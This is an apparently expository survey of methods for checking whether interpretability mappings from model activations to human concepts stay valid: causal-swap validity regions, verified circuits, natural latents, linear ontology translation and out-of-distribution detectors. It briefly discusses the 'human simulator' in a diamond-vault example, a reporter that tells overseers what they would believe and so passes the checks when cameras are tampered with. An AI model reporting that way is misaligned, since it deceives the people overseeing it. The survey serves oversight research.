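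The results are clearer for a second task, evaluating true-or-false formulas with 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, single algorithms explained at most half of the inputs with perfect faithfulness, while one combination explained 75% and another 88%. With a required faithfulness of only 0.8, every algorithm explained all the inputs. The researcher's choice of threshold can therefore expand the measured region from half of the inputs to all of them. A threshold of 0.8 is weak when the answer is true or false, since even an irrelevant swap may give the predicted answer about half of the time.

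### Finding the region and predicting who belongs to it

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure for recognising whether new inputs belong to the region. They start with inputs the model answers correctly, so that a failed swap is evidence against the interpretation rather than the model. They find an alignment with a method such as DAS, then swap values between every pair of inputs in a sample and draw the same kind of graph as Geiger and colleagues, which they call an interchangeability graph.

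They look for a quasi-clique, a group of inputs with at least 98% of the possible connections, rather than a perfect clique. Finding the largest one is computationally hard, so they grow a group from each of the ten best-connected inputs, repeatedly adding whichever input leaves the group most densely connected. They stop when any addition would take the density below 0.98, and keep the largest group. They then train a classifier to predict from an input's features whether it belongs to that group, which serves as a validity check for the mapping.

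Their worked example is a copy of GPT-2 small trained to evaluate a formula about six symbols. Each of three conditions, o1, o2 and o3, compares two of the symbols and is true half of the time. The answer is

o5 = (o1 and o2) or o3

The model gets 99.7% of these right. Li and colleagues looked for the answer o5 inside the model and found a candidate feature at an early position with an IIA of about 0.78. The graph then split the inputs according to whether o1 and o2 were both true. The feature tracked only o3, which is the same as the answer whenever o1 and o2 are not both true:

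| o1 and o2 | o3 | Correct answer (o5) | What the feature encodes | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | false | 37.5% |
| false | true | true | true | 37.5% |
| true | false | true | **false** | 12.5% |
| true | true | true | true | 12.5% |

The shares are based on the assumption that the three conditions are independent. If they are, a feature that tracked o3 perfectly would have an IIA of 81% on random pairs, close to the score that Li and colleagues measured.

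Used as a probe for the answer, this feature is right on 87.5% of inputs and wrong only in the third row. If it encoded the answer, a swap that copied it from a source input in the first row to a base input in the fourth would change the output to false. The model still outputs true, because it stores "o1 and o2" elsewhere and that alone makes the formula true. The feature behaves as the answer under swaps only in the first two rows, which cover 75% of inputs. A mapping can therefore give correct readings on some inputs where the model does not use the feature as the mapping implies, which matters to anyone who wants to control a model through a concept as well as read it.

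The inputs in the last two rows also formed a group with a high IIA, but this is uninformative because the correct answer is true for all of them. Swapping the feature between them should leave the output at true, and would do so whatever the feature encoded. Li and colleagues took the split as a sign that their hypothesis lacked a variable, so they added "o1 and o2" and repeated the procedure. This recovered the whole formula step by step and showed that the model does not use the equivalent formula (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3).

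They next applied the method to an existing model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. Each prompt has ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis is that the model finds the answer by storing the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of the possible connections in the graph existed. The region where the hypothesis worked consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. Most questions about the six in the middle fell outside it.

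A classifier that used only the statement's position selected a group with an IIA of 90% and a density of 81%. Density is lower because a connection requires both swaps to succeed. Another classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. It selected a group with an IIA of 98% and a density of 97%. The activations therefore contain information, beyond the statement's position, about where this interpretation of them fails.

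A third experiment is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for directions that encode the language people speak in a city separately from facts such as its country and time zone. The alignment they found had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out examples. The graph contained two dense groups, one mostly of English-speaking cities and one mostly of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But a swap between San Francisco and London should leave the answer as "English", so it would succeed even if the directions contained nothing about language. Geiger and colleagues' rule that some swaps must change the answer would probably disqualify these groups. The region in the Gemma experiment is better evidence because it includes several positions, and swaps between them should change the answer.

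Li and colleagues tested their classifiers on new inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs. In the Gemma task, all the inputs used the same sentence template, the same lists of people, containers and liquids, and ten statements. The results show that a classifier can extend a measured region to more inputs of a familiar kind, but not that it would detect when a prompt contained thirty statements or told the story in another way. The classifier is itself a learned mapping with its own validity region. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their hypotheses are simple, mostly with a single variable, and that large regions may be harder to find when several variables interact.

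### Do causal variables help on unfamiliar inputs?

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from outside the training distribution in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used variables located by swaps to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer a question correctly. For each of five tasks, they changed the prompts in two ways that should not affect the answer, such as writing prices with a lira sign instead of a dollar sign. Every test set had equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

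The best method tested, counterfactual simulation, starts with ordinary inputs that the model has answered correctly. For each new input, it copies the value of the causal variable into several of these inputs and checks whether the outputs change as the algorithm predicts. If they do, the model has probably computed the variable in its usual way, and the method predicts that the model's answer to the new input is correct. The method needs no examples of wrong answers. The alternatives were the model's confidence in its output and a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt.

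The table gives AUROC figures from Huang and colleagues for one change to each task, with the best of four confidence measures in each row:

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Which person received something? Another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
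| Factual recall, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten tests. On the price task, the probe's AUROC was 0.955 on familiar prompts but fell to 0.627 when the currency format changed. Many features predicted correctness on familiar inputs, but only a few still did on other inputs, and those were mostly features that affected the model's answer. This supports using swaps to choose which features a validity check should monitor.

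A high IIA did not guarantee that a variable would predict correctness on unfamiliar inputs. Some variables in early layers passed nearly every swap but predicted it poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. The advantage was also small on the multiple-choice exam, which mixes subjects such as law and algebra, so researchers know little about the model's algorithm beyond how it handles the question format.

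All of these changes left the task and its correct answer intact. The method assumes that a mechanism that was right on verified inputs will be right elsewhere. The human simulator in the diamond example breaks this assumption. It performs the same computation before and after a thief tampers with the camera, so counterfactual simulation would probably accept its answer even when misleading footage makes that answer wrong.

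### Regions with a proof

Pîslar and colleagues could test every possible input because their tasks were so small. In larger tasks, researchers measure the region from a sample of inputs, so the mapping might fail on untested inputs within it. In 2026, several groups used formal verification, which proves a property for every input in a specified set. They mostly studied circuits, small parts of a network that supposedly produce a particular behaviour by themselves.

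Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the guarantee in much the same way as a validity region. For a set of inputs Z and a tolerance δ, they require

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

Z consists of a small neighbourhood around each of several images, so it contains infinitely many slightly altered versions of them. To prove the condition, the method joins the network and its circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and an automatic verifier bounds the difference between the two outputs. The method then removes components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

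On four image datasets, circuits found by the usual method, which checks only sampled images, met the condition throughout the neighbourhood in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The verified circuits always met it and were only slightly larger. The proofs took 3 to 50 minutes per circuit on average, compared with less than a second for sampling. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proof and verification methods for circuits still work only on small models.

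Researchers can verify language models in a narrower sense. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, which move information between words, in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had identified two heads that both respond to repeated names. On 60 test sentences, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that the word each head attends to most would stay the same under any small change to the numbers representing the input. For the smallest changes, they succeeded on all 60 sentences for one head but on only one for the other, although the two heads had looked alike when researchers inspected one input at a time.

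These neighbourhoods are tiny. The larger changes that Zhang and colleagues tested were 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest point where one word or word fragment is replaced by another. The proof shows that the behaviour is not a numerical accident, but it covers only one sentence because no other sentence lies inside such a region.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify something different, namely that a circuit does not depend on a few of the examples used to find it. They repeatedly delete a random part of the examples, search for the circuit again and keep only the components on which the searches agree strongly enough. For each of the others, the method abstains. If each example has probability p of deletion and a component must win more than a share τ of the votes, its status provably survives any

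r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

additions, removals or replacements of examples. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. A circuit for recognising African crocodiles kept components that respond to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds, which had presumably appeared in some of the photographs. The certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on unfamiliar kinds of images. That improvement is an experimental finding, since the proof covers only changes to the set of examples.

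Unlike the proofs by Hadad, Zhang and Anani and their colleagues, the proof in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) compares a model's output with the correct value of a human concept. The concept is whether a piece of text needs a single or a double closing quotation mark. A short program defines the right answer, and a solver proved that a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small gives it on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. To make the proof feasible, Somani had to rebuild the model, replacing some of its attention heads with simple programs and removing a standard type of layer. The solver also found an input outside the list where the proven property fails. The result is close to a certified validity region, but it requires a program that gives the right answer for every prompt. Nobody can write such a program to determine whether the diamond is in the vault from the predictor's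 activations alone.

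## When is a concept guaranteed to translate?

To measure a validity region, people need states where they already know the concept's value, and they often lack such states for the situations that worry them most. Some theorists have therefore looked for conditions that guarantee a concept carries over to another model of the world, whatever that model's internals.

### Fitting a new ontology to an old one

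*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early attempt to address what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces the ontology in which the goal was written. An agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, the goal needs a translation, because atoms are not clearly defined objects in that model and it may not mention them at all.

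De Blanc treats each ontology as a machine with a finite number of hidden states. A matrix Tˣ gives the probability that action x leads from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Both ontologies have the same actions and sensor readings. The translation is a matrix φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a second matrix ψ goes from old states to new ones. With a good pair, each model can simulate the other. One can translate a new state into old terms, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc searches for the pair with the smallest total mismatch:

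Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The subscript 0 marks the old ontology and 1 the new one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence summed over all the states. This divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

In the worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best mapping from ten searches matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, matched the new second and fourth cells to the old second and third, and split the new middle cell about equally between those two old cells. The agent's goal is therefore still to stand at the right end.

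This method always gives every new state some translation into old states, because every column of φ must add up to 1. The search returns the best translation available, even if all of them are bad. Only the mismatch left over at the end could serve as a warning. De Blanc doesn't use it as one, but it is a sum over states, so it could be inspected state by state. In the corridor, the printed matrices leave a mismatch of about 0.5 bits for each end cell of the new model, 1.8 or 1.9 bits for the cells next to them, and 3.0 bits for the middle cell, which has no counterpart in the old corridor.

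That is encouraging, but the mismatch measures how well the two ontologies simulate each other, not whether a particular concept translates. The middle cell, for example, has the worst score, yet it is clearly not the right end of the corridor. A more detailed model will also leave some mismatch almost everywhere, so someone has to decide how much mismatch is too much.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for a guarantee that a concept will translate, rather than a best-fit mapping. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but doesn't observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas. They ask when one agent can be sure that its latent is a function of another agent's latents, without knowing what those latents are.

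Their answer uses two conditions on a latent Λ and two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. **Mediation** means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known. In the gas, Λ is the temperature, and once you know it, knowing how the molecules move in one region doesn't help predict how they move in the other. **Redundancy** means that either part alone is enough to determine Λ. A thermometer in either region, for example, gives the temperature of the whole gas. A latent that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent.

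The main theorem is that a mediator determines anything redundantly encoded. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and each of them determines another latent Λ′, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. Intuitively, anything X₁ and X₂ share has to go through Λ. Both contain Λ′, so Λ must contain it too.

An AI's latents determine a human concept if people could work out the concept from either of two parts of the world alone, and the latents explain everything that connects those parts. This is true however alien the latents are in other respects.

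Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further constraints, no weaker conditions guarantee translation. They assume that both agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and that each agent's latents mediate between the two. The first agent can then guarantee that its latent is a function of the second agent's latents if and only if its latent is natural. The "if" part follows from the main theorem. For the "only if" part, they note that the second agent could use X₁ itself as its latent, because X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. It could also use X₂. To guarantee translation in both cases, the first agent's latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

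Real concepts satisfy these conditions only approximately, so the theorem has a version with error terms:

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε_med

H(Λ′ | X₁) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ′ | X₂) ≤ ε_red

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The first line limits how much information the two parts still carry about each other once Λ is known. The second limits the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains when only one part is known. The third, which is the conclusion, limits the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains when Λ is known. All three quantities are measured in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty.

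Their numerical example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and records the median of each batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε_med is 0. The two medians usually match, and seeing only the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

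### What the guarantee assumes

The assumption that both agents predict the observables alike applies only to X₁ and X₂, which need not include everything the agents know about. An AI could be far better than people at predicting chemistry and still agree with them about where the furniture is. But agreement on X₁ and X₂ has to be exact. Wentworth and Lorell show in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that close agreement is not enough.

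Their counterexample is a channel that carries a million-bit message. One agent is almost certain that the output is a perfect copy of the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated to it. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion. By the usual measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, which is tiny compared with the message. Yet the natural latent is the entire message for the first agent and empty for the second, so nobody could compute the first latent from the second.

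A partial repair is to construct the latents by resampling each variable given the others. The two agents then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the message, although the latents still differ by a million bits. It seems right that the agents' concepts should differ, since the agents live in different worlds, but that doesn't help someone who needs a translation. Fifty bits of evidence would be enough to turn one agent's beliefs into the other's, so an AI that learns one decisive fact could lose a concept that had translated perfectly until then. In the comments on an online version of *Natural Latents*, a reader proposes letting an AI gather more information and then reading the human concept off its updated latents. A coauthor replies that updates of this kind would probably run into the same problem.

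A little noise can also destroy an exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) considers two observations of the same random bit. If one observation has a 1% chance of being replaced by a fresh coin flip, the two still share 0.955 bits of information, but there is no longer any quantity that each determines with certainty. Allowing approximate latents can still leave some error. According to *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), from the same series, if two people each see a separate run of rolls of a biased die, roughly half a bit of information about the bias is available only to someone who sees both runs, however long the runs are.

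The half bit is less serious than it sounds. It arises because doubling the data always halves the variance of an estimate. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 flips of a nearly fair coin reduces the typical error from about 0.5 percentage points to 0.35. A mapping with a tolerance of two percentage points would work with the estimate from either run. An error in bits therefore does not convert directly into the tolerance that defines a validity region.

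A more serious limitation is that the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. It doesn't show how to find it, or that a trained mapping is the right one. In the vault example, training could produce the human simulator even if the direct translator exists.

### Comparing separate parts of a single state

The theorem is about averages over a probability distribution, but a validity check has to work for a single state, and the coin example shows how much the two can differ. About 6% of coins have a bias within 0.03 of one half, and these account for most of the 0.058 bits. For a coin with a bias of 0.6, the chance that two batches have different medians is less than one in a billion. For an exactly fair coin, that chance is one half, and knowing the bias reveals nothing about the median, so a full bit of uncertainty remains instead of 0.12.

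An average limits how common such cases can be. If the average uncertainty is at most 0.12 bits, then at most 24% of coins can have half a bit or more of uncertainty, and the actual figure is about 4%. But this limit holds only for coins drawn from the original distribution, so it gives almost no protection to someone who later receives a bag of nearly fair coins.

One response is to require that a latent stay approximately natural when the proportions of different kinds of situation in a mixed distribution change. *A Robust Natural Latent over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* shows that such a latent is also approximately natural within each kind. The requirement would expose a concept that seemed natural only because the cases where it fails were rare. It does not cover kinds of situation left out of the mixture.

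The mediation condition can't be tested directly in a single state, because it is a claim about independence and one state has no correlations to measure. The redundancy condition is more promising. If X₁ and X₂ each determine the concept, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and anyone can check whether this equation holds in one state.

Temperature, for example, is the same in every region of a gas at equilibrium. If a partition separates half of the gas at 290 K from the other half at 350 K, a mapping that averages over all the molecules returns 320 K, an ordinary temperature that describes neither half. The gas as a whole has no single temperature, which makes this a small case of what Armstrong calls model splintering. Separate readings from the two halves reveal the problem.

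Wentworth and Lorell do not propose this as a check, but it follows naturally from the redundancy condition. Let t₁(s), …, tₖ(s) be estimates of the concept from k separate parts of state s. If the concept has a value c(s) and every estimate is within ε of it, then no two estimates can differ by more than 2ε. The check is therefore to flag the state when

maxᵢ tᵢ(s) − minᵢ tᵢ(s) > 2ε

With a tolerance of 1 K, the estimates for the divided gas differ by 60 K, which exceeds the limit of 2 K, so the check flags it. A flag proves that either the concept has no value in this state or at least one estimate is wrong by more than ε. It does not prove that the main mapping is wrong, because the cause might be one broken thermometer. The check needs no labels for the new state and does not depend on whether the state is familiar. A gas at a uniform 500 K would pass even if all the earlier examples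 had been near 300 K, provided the thermometers still worked.

Estimates of a concept can agree and all be wrong, as when every thermometer reads 5 K too high, so agreement proves much less than disagreement. Suppose two estimates of a yes-or-no concept are each wrong in 10% of states. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of states, and comparing them misses only those errors. If they always fail together, comparing them misses all 10%. Estimates from the same training data or the same network are likely to fail together. In the chakra conversation, the truth probe reversed at every layer where factuality was readable, so comparing layers would not have revealed the reversal.

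Comparing the vault's cameras has the same weakness. It can reveal tampering with one camera, because that camera's picture may no longer match the others. But if a thief feeds every camera a consistent false scene, human simulators applied to the separate feeds would all report that the diamond is safe.

Chance can also hide a failure. For example, "the side this coin favours" has no value for a fair coin, yet two batches of flips will still agree half the time. Four batches will all agree only one time in eight, so splitting the evidence into more parts helps, as long as each part is large enough to give a good estimate.

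Many concepts are not redundantly encoded. For example, if only one camera can see the diamond, the other cameras can't be used to check what it shows. The reader who proposed sending an AI out for more information similarly argued that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not come close to determining. The check suits concepts like temperature much better than concepts like honesty, where it is unclear what the separate parts would be.

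### Translating between lists of features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a condition that does not require redundancy but does require the translation to be linear. They represent a person's ontology as a function λ that assigns a list of feature strengths to each possible course of events ξ. An AI's ontology λ̂ does the same with the AI's own features. A linear translation is a matrix Ψ for which

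Ψ λ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every ξ

A person who sees only part of what happened will have beliefs about those features. If the same matrix translates these beliefs correctly, then the AI's features can express any values and any feedback that the person's features can. This assumes that people value a course of events by a weighted sum of its features.

By linear algebra, Ψ exists exactly when every linear relation among the AI's lists also holds among the person's. For example, if two courses of events have identical lists in the AI's ontology but different lists in the person's, no translation is possible. This suggests another check on individual states. If the AI's list for a new state is a weighted sum of its lists for labelled examples, the labels determine the new state's human features. Otherwise, the labels alone leave some of those features undetermined.

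Lang and Forré prove a similar result about learning what a person values. Feedback determines the value of a course of events if its true features are a weighted sum of the features the person believed they saw in the cases they rated. In one of their examples, a person rates four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. The believed strength of "vulnerability" is then zero in all four, so no weighted sum can match the code that contains one. A system that learned to reward vulnerabilities would fit the feedback perfectly. Adding one piece of code whose vulnerability the person notices is enough to rule this out, even though they still miss the first one, provided that the system knows what the person believed in each case.

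The check on weighted sums becomes useless once there are enough labels. If a layer produces 4,000 activation values, 4,000 labelled examples can be enough to express every possible state as a weighted sum, and the check will then never flag anything. After that, any guarantee of translation depends entirely on the assumption that one linear translation holds everywhere. Lang and Forré suggest that sparse autoencoders might supply such translations in practice, but this is a preliminary proposal that they have not tested.

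## Does detecting unfamiliar inputs detect a failed mapping?

Testing a mapping shows how it performs only on the kinds of input tested, so a natural precaution is to distrust it on unfamiliar ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection automates this precaution by scoring how unfamiliar each input is and flagging those whose score passes a threshold. Researchers have developed these scores mainly for image classifiers, where the mapping turns a picture into a label such as "cat". Many of the scores are easy to add because they need no retraining and no examples of unfamiliar inputs. They are useful as validity checks only if the unfamiliar inputs are the ones on which the mapping fails.

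### Four scores

The last layer of a classifier gives each class k a number zₖ called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest score, maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the largest of these:

MSP(x) = maxₖ exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A low MSP counts as a sign of unfamiliarity, because the classifier does not strongly favour any label. The energy score uses the same logits differently:

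E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

High energy is a warning sign that an input is unfamiliar. The logits (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) both give a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.79, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Their energies are −2.2 and −12.2, because energy also depends on the overall size of the logits, which tend to be larger on familiar inputs.

Two other scores measure distances between features h(x), the activations just before the logits. Mahalanobis distance compares an input with the average features μₖ of each class:

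D²(x) = minₖ (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose there is one class with its mean at (0, 0), and two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. For a point (a, b), the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

The point (1.5, −1.5) has a squared distance of 8.55 / 0.19 = 45, while (2, 2) has only 0.8 / 0.19 = 4.2. In ordinary distance, (2, 2) is farther from the mean, at 2.8 compared with 2.1. But the two features usually rise and fall together, so a point where one is high and the other low is much more unusual than a point where both are high.

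Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the kth closest training example, x₍ₖ₎:

dₖ(x) = ‖h(x) − h(x₍ₖ₎)‖

Nearest-neighbour distance requires no assumption about the shape of the training data. If the training examples form a ring, the centre of the ring has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, but nearest-neighbour distance would flag it because no example lies near it.

### Confidence and likelihood can point the wrong way

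Confidence scores such as MSP assume that a classifier becomes less sure as inputs become stranger. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks, a common type, do almost the opposite. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains, a network of ReLUs divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. After that, the gaps between logits grow in proportion to the distance travelled. If there are two logits and the gap between them is half the distance, the MSP is 0.73 at distance 2, 0.993 at distance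 10 and 0.99995 at distance 20.

Pixel values have a maximum, so images can't move away forever. Hein and colleagues also proposed a training method that lowers confidence on distant inputs, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class can prevent the problem. But confidence can still mislead badly on ordinary images. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained a network on 500 handwritten digits and showed it characters from other alphabets. The largest logit had an AUROC of 0.056 as a detector, which means that it was nearly always higher for the foreign characters than for the digits. (Averaging the logits over many sampled versions of a Bayesian network raised this to 0.999.)

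Generative models can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs even though they learn which inputs are probable. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. They suggest that the models captured low-level statistics of the images instead of their meaning.

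An input can also have high likelihood without being typical. In 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence is all heads, but it would practically never occur. A detector that flags only low-likelihood inputs would accept it.

Even a perfect model of the familiar data may not give the best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with variance 1. Scoring inputs by their likelihood under the correct familiar curve gives an AUROC of about 0.86. An incorrect model centred far to the left gives 0.92, because its unfamiliarity score keeps rising as inputs move right, and the unfamiliar inputs in this example are on the right. The best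 score depends on where the unfamiliar inputs are, and the familiar data does not contain that information.

### When can a detector be learned?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a 2022 paper that turned this difficulty into a theorem. A learning algorithm sees examples only from the familiar distribution. If a share α of later inputs is unfamiliar, the risk of a detector h is

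R(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

where R_in and R_out are its error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable if some algorithm approaches the lowest achievable risk as it sees more examples, whichever pair of distributions it faces.

If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can come from any pair of distributions, no algorithm can always learn the best detector, because the two distributions may overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and unfamiliar inputs lie either between 0 and 0.1 or between 0.9 and 1. The best detector is different in each case, but the training data is the same, so no algorithm can match the best detector in both. In some settings, learning is impossible even when the distributions don't overlap. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable across all non-overlapping pairs only if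 the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the result offers little reassurance in practice.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detection isn't always learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, even if the number of examples needed can depend on the particular distributions. This disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper. Unfamiliar inputs could lie in the gaps between examples, however many one collects. Detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from the familiar ones. The algorithm then accepts any input within τ of a training example, which is equivalent to using nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become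 rarer as examples fill the familiar region. If that region also has a limited size, one can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data has helpful properties of this kind. The theorems therefore don't rule out successful OOD detection, but they show that it depends on an assumption about inputs nobody has seen yet.

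### No score is best everywhere

Recent comparisons are consistent with the theory that there is no universal detector. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 image classifiers that had the same architecture and training images but different training methods. The kind of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of detector with classifier explained another 21%. SCALE, the detector with the best average rank, did much worse with some training methods. Detection improved with classifier accuracy up to the level of the original training method, then declined slightly as newer methods raised accuracy further.

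Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores for detecting unfamiliar images, which they sorted into near, middle and far groups by how much their content differed from the training images. With a convolutional network, energy and the largest logit did best on the near group, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the difference grew. With vision transformers, scores that measure how badly a few main directions reconstruct an input's features were among the best in all three groups.

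They also tried to choose detectors without any unfamiliar data, using eight measurements of how tightly a classifier's features cluster. When they moved from one convolutional network to another, the shortlist they got this way came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible choice than the strongest single detector did. On fine-tuned transformers and on a larger set of ImageNet models, it did about as well as a random shortlist of the same length. Someone who deploys a mapping usually doesn't know which shift is coming, so they can't look up the best detector for it.

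### Unfamiliar inputs and failed mappings

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs could be a poor check on whether a mapping still holds. Suppose a mapping receives 1,000 inputs and fails on 18 of the 900 familiar ones (2%) and 30 of the 100 unfamiliar ones (30%). Unfamiliarity is then good evidence of failure. But a detector that flags exactly the 100 unfamiliar inputs misses 18 of the 48 failures, and 70 of its flags are on inputs where the mapping works.

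Road photographs illustrate why it isn't sufficient. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, averaged a network's activations over 100 photographs of Indian roads and scaled the result to add up to 1. They then measured how far other photographs departed from this profile:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

Q is the profile, P is the scaled activation pattern of the new photograph, and i runs over the neurons. Photographs of Turkish roads consistently departed further from the profile than other photographs of Indian roads did, though "road" applies to them just as clearly. In the same study, photographs of standing cats matched a profile of sleeping cats about as well as other photographs of sleeping cats did. The size of the departure depends on which differences the network encodes, which may not be the differences that matter to the concept. Ponde and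 colleagues did not measure whether a road classifier makes more mistakes in Turkey, but Guérin and colleagues found that their classifier still labelled most slightly brightened photographs correctly.

For the opposite case, Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. It has no correct label for a dog, so it gets every one wrong. But it never had to learn what separates dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlap heavily. Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing at detecting the dogs as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 0.537. In Garov and Chaudhuri's terms, there may well be a gap between photographs of cats and dogs, but the network's features don't preserve it.

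Failures also occur on inputs from the training distribution itself. Krumpl and colleagues split the familiar images by whether the classifier labelled them correctly, and the AUROC of three detectors on different comparisons was as follows:

| Detector | Unfamiliar images vs. correctly labelled familiar ones | Unfamiliar images vs. mislabelled familiar ones | Mislabelled vs. correctly labelled familiar images |
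|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

Of the methods in the table, GRAM, which compares statistics of the features across many layers, responds most specifically to unfamiliarity. Its score does not depend on whether the classifier is right, which is desirable for OOD detection but makes it useless as a validity check on familiar images. The standard classifier in the study mislabels about 24% of those images. MSP often fails to distinguish mislabeled familiar images from unfamiliar ones, which makes it a worse OOD detector, but a validity check should flag both.

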